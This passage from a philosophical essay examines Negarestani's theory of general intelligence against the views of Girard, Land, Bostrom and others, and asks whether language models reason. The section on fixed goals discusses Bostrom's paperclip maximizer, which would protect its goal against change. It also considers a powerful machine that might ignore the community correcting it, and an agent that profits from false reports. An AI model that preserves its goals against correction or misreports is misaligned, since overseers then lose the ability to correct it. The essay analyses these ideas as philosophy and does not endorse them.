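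Let *E* be a set of designs, and let *E*<sup>⊥</sup> be the set of all designs orthogonal to every member of *E*. One can think of *E*<sup>⊥</sup> as the tests that all members of *E* pass. Repeating the operation gives *E*<sup>⊥⊥</sup>, the set of all designs that pass those tests. If *E*<sup>⊥⊥</sup> contains only members of *E*, so that *E* = *E*<sup>⊥⊥</sup>, Girard calls *E* a behaviour, and it serves as a type.

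Suppose the tests are the questions that S can raise about an object's colour. If Kanzi's strategies for defending "the block is red" and "the block is blue" can both handle these questions, they have the same type. A strategy for defending "the block is heavy" would fail if it had no answer to a question about shades. A player who gives up at once also passes every test, since orthogonality requires only that the dialogue end with a daimon. Girard therefore requires, among other things, that a winning design never give up.

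In a diagram at the end of his lecture manuscript, Negarestani defines types in almost the same way, as sets of processes that behave alike with respect to duality, the pairing of a process with its counterpart. This lets him move from syntax to something like meaning. The type of a claim consists in how one can challenge and defend it, so nobody has to assign it a meaning from outside.

It is less clear how Kanzi could use such types. A type may involve infinitely many tests, and Kanzi can only go through some of them. Also, no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs will finish interacting, which follows from Turing's work on undecidable problems. Triple Ampersand criticizes Negarestani for explaining mind through computation while giving undecidability too little attention. People manage with a limited number of challenges and assume the rest would go the same way,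 and Kanzi would need a similar habit.

Negarestani also connects types with Kant's three syntheses. He describes a progression from untyped regularities in perception to typed ones that capture shape and geometry, and then to "trans-typified" ones that involve concepts. Kanzi might first register that some grey patches move together, then track one shape as it turns, and finally judge that the shape is a monkey and that monkeys climb. Engineers can build systems that do the first two. The diagram shows the third as judgements that combine deterministic and non-deterministic computation, but doesn't specify how to construct them as definitely as Girard does for types.

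## Disputes over what general intelligence requires

Kanzi becomes a general intelligence only by learning a language among other speakers. Many philosophers doubt that every general intelligence would have to develop this way. Some also reject Negarestani's claims that learning from patterns can't be the whole of a mind and that a machine able to reason could not have a fixed goal.

### Language and community

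*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. The more kinds of goals and environments a creature can handle, the more general its intelligence. The definition doesn't mention language or other agents. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling.

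Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject human performance as the standard. People can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all human plans fail in the deep sea. Every intelligence has gaps like these, and there is no neutral way to weigh one creature's gaps against another's. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make. An image classifier may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

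Negarestani would find this definition too thin, for the same reason he rejects hard parochialism. In his published conversation with Mackay, he distinguishes intelligent behaviour, such as solving problems, from a mind, which makes the world intelligible. He denies that piling up learning algorithms could give a machine standards for judging and revising its own results.

The dispute is partly about what "general intelligence" means, but it also involves an empirical question about which goals a creature can reach without language. Many animals can find food in an unfamiliar forest, but finding out whether matter consists of atoms may be impossible for a creature that can't state a theory and have others dispute it. Negarestani's definition of AGI covers everything humans can do, so it includes goals that may require language.

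People who lose their language provide a partial test. In *Agrammatic but Numerate* (2005), Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage. The men could not reliably tell from a sentence who had done what to whom, but they could still do subtraction and calculations with brackets, where order matters just as much. So some structured thought can continue without grammar. But Negarestani's claim is about how a mind acquires such abilities, and these men had learned to speak and calculate before their injuries.

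Nick Land, a British philosopher who strongly influenced Negarestani's first book, thinks that a machine can separate truth from error without discussion. *Intelligence and Spirit* never names Land, but Le thinks he is its main target and defends him. Land's example is Bitcoin. Digital money is easy to copy, so somebody, ordinarily a bank, has to make sure that nobody spends the same coin twice. In Bitcoin, many computers hold copies of one ledger, and some of them compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. The winner adds the next batch of payments. A cheat would have to outpace the rest of the network to rewrite the ledger, so the participants can agree on who owns what without trusting one another or giving reasons. Le concludes that reasoning in language is only one kind of intelligence, and perhaps an inferior one, since people make mistakes and have biases.

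Bitcoin's own history weakens the example. In August 2010, someone exploited a flaw in the software to create more than 184 billion bitcoins, although the system should never produce more than 21 million. The software accepted the transaction, but developers noticed, published a correction and got enough of the network to abandon the version of the ledger that contained it. The machines had applied their rules, and people who knew the purpose of those rules had to judge that the result was wrong.

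In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), Negarestani accuses Land of treating selection, whether by markets, war or time, as the final standard, so that whatever survives deserves to. Negarestani grants that hunting and being hunted probably helped to produce abilities such as anticipating a moving target, but denies that we can learn from this ancestry what correct reasoning is. A norm specifies which moves are allowed, what counts as a failure and how to repair it, and none of this can be inferred from the fact that something survived.

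Le has a better example in connectionism, the approach to AI that uses networks of simple units. These networks develop complex behaviour by adjusting the links between units, without needing to be given symbolic rules. They have become far more capable since Le wrote in 2019, but the most general of them learned from human text. *Language and Thought* (2025) describes large language models as the only AI systems with substantial success at reasoning across many domains. This is some evidence for a link between language and general intelligence, but it isn't conclusive, because text is also the largest available record of what people know, and a network might benefit more from the knowledge than from the language. A system that matched language models across many domains after learning only from video, games and physical experiments would be strong evidence against Negarestani's view.

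David Roden's objection uses hypothetical beings rather than any existing machine. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), he imagines artificial or altered descendants of humanity that no longer depend on the network of people, tools and institutions that produced them. His disconnection thesis defines posthumans by this independence alone, so it leaves open whether they would have a language, or even beliefs and desires. Roden thinks philosophers can't settle this in advance and people would find out only by making or meeting posthumans.

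Moynihan replies on Negarestani's behalf that anyone who talks about possible minds must already be able to tell consistent descriptions from inconsistent ones, and that this limits which posthumans make sense. But it limits only what we can intelligibly describe. A posthuman need not share the abilities of the philosopher who describes it, just as a bat need not understand zoology. Negarestani makes a stronger point when he asks why anyone would call such a thing intelligent, since without some criterion a storm might count too. Roden's thesis gives no criterion, and it would be hard to recognize a case that confirmed the thesis.

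Mackay's question about sexuality and dreams raises a different doubt, since some writers on AI think real intelligence would never emerge in agents without an irrational drive. Negarestani answered, "Grow up!" He thought people were demanding emotions from machines without knowing what emotions consist of. Hoping that something will happen differs in kind from feeling sad. He sided with the Stoics, who held that emotions contain beliefs. Someone who fears a dog, for example, believes that it may bite. Reason can examine such beliefs, and Negarestani thinks it could also devise new emotions that evolution never provided.

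This shows that the question needs refining, but Negarestani treats the equally vague question "What is mind?" as a reason to do more work. Kanzi's wired-in goals also give it something like drives from the start. It remains unclear why Kanzi would come to care whether its reports are true when a false report gets it what it needs. Negarestani speaks of a striving to become better, and Mackay pointed out that human intelligence grew out of much blinder strivings. Negarestani accepted this, but said that natural processes can condition a mind without steering it.

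### Learning from patterns

In the appendix to *Intelligence and Spirit*, Negarestani criticizes a view of superintelligence that he attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, an ideal mind assigns a probability to every hypothesis and updates it as evidence comes in. Negarestani argues that such induction, drawing general conclusions from observed cases, can't amount to general intelligence by itself.

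According to Le, Negarestani begins with David Hume's problem of induction. However often a regularity has held, it does not follow that it will hold next time. Induction's past success can't justify relying on it, because that argument is itself inductive.

Le mentions two later versions of the problem. Nelson Goodman's version is about which regularities to project onto unexamined cases. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone first examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports predicting that emeralds first examined from 2030 on will be green and that they will be blue.

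Hilary Putnam's version is mathematical. For any computer program that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, we can build a string by running the program at each step and writing down the digit it did *not* predict. If it first predicts 0, the string starts with 1. If it then predicts 1, the next digit is 0. The string follows a definite rule, since a second program could generate it, yet the first program gets every digit wrong. Every computable predictor therefore has some computable pattern it can never learn.

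Negarestani next argues that an inductive learner has to take the reliability of its remembered records for granted, because it generalizes from them. As Bertrand Russell pointed out, the universe could have come into existence five minutes ago, with false memories of a longer past.

A defender of induction might tell the learner to prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, which would seem to favour "green" over "grue". Negarestani considers this a practical rule that does not guarantee truth, because a false theory may be simpler than the true one. For example, circular orbits are simpler than elliptical ones, but Kepler found that the planets follow ellipses. Negarestani concludes that a general intelligence must combine induction with other methods of inquiry, and that nobody yet fully understands how people rank them.

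Most of these arguments show only that induction offers no guarantees, which is equally true of every other way of learning about the world. If the universe began five minutes ago, a community's archives are as false as a lone machine's memory. Putnam's construction also works against a whole community of automata if a computer can simulate that community. Goodman's problem supports Negarestani more, because a learner needs some way of sorting things before it can find patterns in them. An engineer could reply that a network's design and training provide one, as evolution did for animals. Negarestani would then want the machine to be able to question how it sorts things.

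AI systems now do things that look very unlike extrapolating from past cases. In August 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, listed some of the ten major open problems that an OpenAI model had solved. One result was a group that is not "sofic". A group is an algebraic structure that describes symmetries, and roughly, it is sofic if permutations of finite sets can imitate it as closely as one likes. Mathematicians had known of no exception, so a learner that only extrapolated from known cases would have predicted that the next group would be sofic too. Another result concerned a problem about quantum games that Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, recalls working on for a couple of years as a graduate student.

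These systems show that a network can acquire deductive skill through statistical training, which counts against the view that such training can produce only more statistics. Because a proof is a deduction, they don't show that induction is enough for reasoning. The results fit Negarestani's claim that intelligence combines several methods. He told Mackay that statistics and computation could capture conceptual activity, given several levels of description and different models of computation.

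Success in mathematics may not carry over to other work. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against inferring broad abilities from excellent performance on one type of task. Mathematics is also unusual because a computer can check a formal proof and reject every faulty step, much as S rejects Kanzi's false reports. Nothing comparable exists for an essay on justice. If AI systems turned out to be weaker at such open-ended tasks, Negarestani could explain this by the lack of challenge. But a plainer explanation would be that developers find it easier to reward a system when they can check its answers automatically. To decide between the two, researchers could give some systems more data on open-ended tasks and others more practice in defending their answers against critics, and see which improved more.

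Philosophers also disagree about whether a language model that produces an argument is reasoning. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) contrasts two accounts of inference. Paul Boghossian requires a reasoner to take the premises as supporting the conclusion, which is why we can blame people for reasoning badly. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum also count many quicker, unconscious transitions between mental states as inferences. A machine could meet their standard more easily than Boghossian's. Negarestani is closer to Boghossian because he emphasizes responsibility.

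*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies Brandom's inferentialism to the question. Brandom thinks speakers keep score of what they and others have committed themselves to and are entitled to claim. On the paper's account, language models only propose moves in this game, and people decide whether the moves are good. Computer-checked proofs are a partial exception, because a program can determine whether each step follows, but people still have to decide whether the formal statement expresses the conjecture they cared about.

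Reto Gubelmann argues that training with human feedback brings language models into some of the norm-governed practices of human speakers. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) rejects this on the grounds that a reward signal is not a reason and that a model inherits its competence from the people who wrote its training text. The point about reasons is strong, but inheritance alone can't disqualify a machine, because children also inherit their language, and Kanzi, Negarestani's automaton, gets its language from its guardians.

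It matters more whether the machine stands by its claims. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) points out that a model can assert a statement in one context and deny it in another without registering the conflict. It also cites tests in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacies unless the prompt asked for criticism. Those models are several generations old, and newer ones can at least lay out their reasons. Aaronson (2026) notes that readers can follow how a GPT model solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. A better test would be whether a system that withdraws a claim also withdraws every conclusion it drew from that claim, including in later conversations.

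Both sides can cite language models as evidence because the models learn from human text. They don't refute Negarestani's view that a general intelligence needs a community behind it, since millions of people wrote the text they learned from. But they learned mostly from a record of other people's conversations, without anything like Kanzi's apprenticeship, so a machine may be able to get much of what a community offers without growing up in one.

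### Fixed goals and open reasons

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means, roughly, skill at finding means to ends. His best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could master chemistry, engineering and persuasion to turn everything within reach into paperclips. It would also protect its goal, because a later version of itself with a different goal would make fewer paperclips.

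Negarestani denies that this machine could have general intelligence. In a passage that Moynihan quotes, he writes that an artificial agent with the full range of human conceptual abilities "can have neither indelible norms nor fixed goals", even if someone originally wired it to maximize paperclips. The machine would have to interpret its goal, for instance by deciding whether a clip too small to hold paper still counts. Interpreting a goal takes concepts, and on Negarestani's account, having concepts involves a practice of giving and asking for reasons. A machine that can ask for reasons for its methods can also ask why it should want paperclips. Le explains that, on Negarestani's view, such a machine could revise its goals in discussion with people or other machines, so nobody need fear a malevolent AGI.

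Moynihan supports this by arguing that a rule prescribes what ought to happen, including in cases that never arise, so no list of facts about what does happen can replace it. An agent that follows rules can therefore be wrong and try to be more right. He thinks Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves this out and so leads inevitably to fears of a machine that only wants more of something. He considers those fears probably overwrought.

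But Bostrom's paperclip maximizer can also try to be more right. If it overestimates a factory's output, it will correct the estimate. It could understand the question "Why paperclips?" and truthfully answer that nothing else matters to it. Similarly, a mother can accept that evolution explains her love for her children and still love them, and she would refuse a drug that made her indifferent to them. An argument can change an agent's goal only if it appeals to something the agent already cares about.

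Negarestani can reply that weighing values is one of the human abilities in his definition, so a machine that never questions its goal isn't an AGI. This reply preserves his definition, but the machine would be no less dangerous, because it could still outdo people at everything it needed to achieve its goal.

Open-mindedness does not guarantee improvement either. In his 2025 essay for Triple Ampersand, Negarestani concedes that a creature able to revise itself can produce better errors as easily as better truths. He therefore wants procedures and institutions that expose claims to counterargument and possible refutation. This is sensible, but it makes safety depend on the community as well as on the machine's reason, and a sufficiently powerful machine might have no need to listen to the community.

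Land rejects Bostrom's thesis for a different reason. According to Le, Land argues that an agent that wants anything must also want the intelligence to get it, so intelligence is the real goal behind every goal. On this view, a fully reflective machine would realize this and devote itself to becoming more intelligent. The premise is plausible, and Bostrom also expects most agents to seek more intelligence as a means. But it doesn't follow that intelligence is their real goal, just as breathing isn't what people want most even though they need to breathe to do anything. A paperclip maximizer would stop improving itself once further improvement would reduce the total number of paperclips it could make.

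Researchers could test part of the dispute by training systems towards arbitrary goals and then trying to argue them out of those goals without retraining. The results would favour Negarestani if better reasoners gave up such goals more readily, and Bostrom if they only became better at defending them. But a system trained on human text has also absorbed human values and doubts, so if it gave up a goal, it might be reasoning its way out or falling back on what people usually say.
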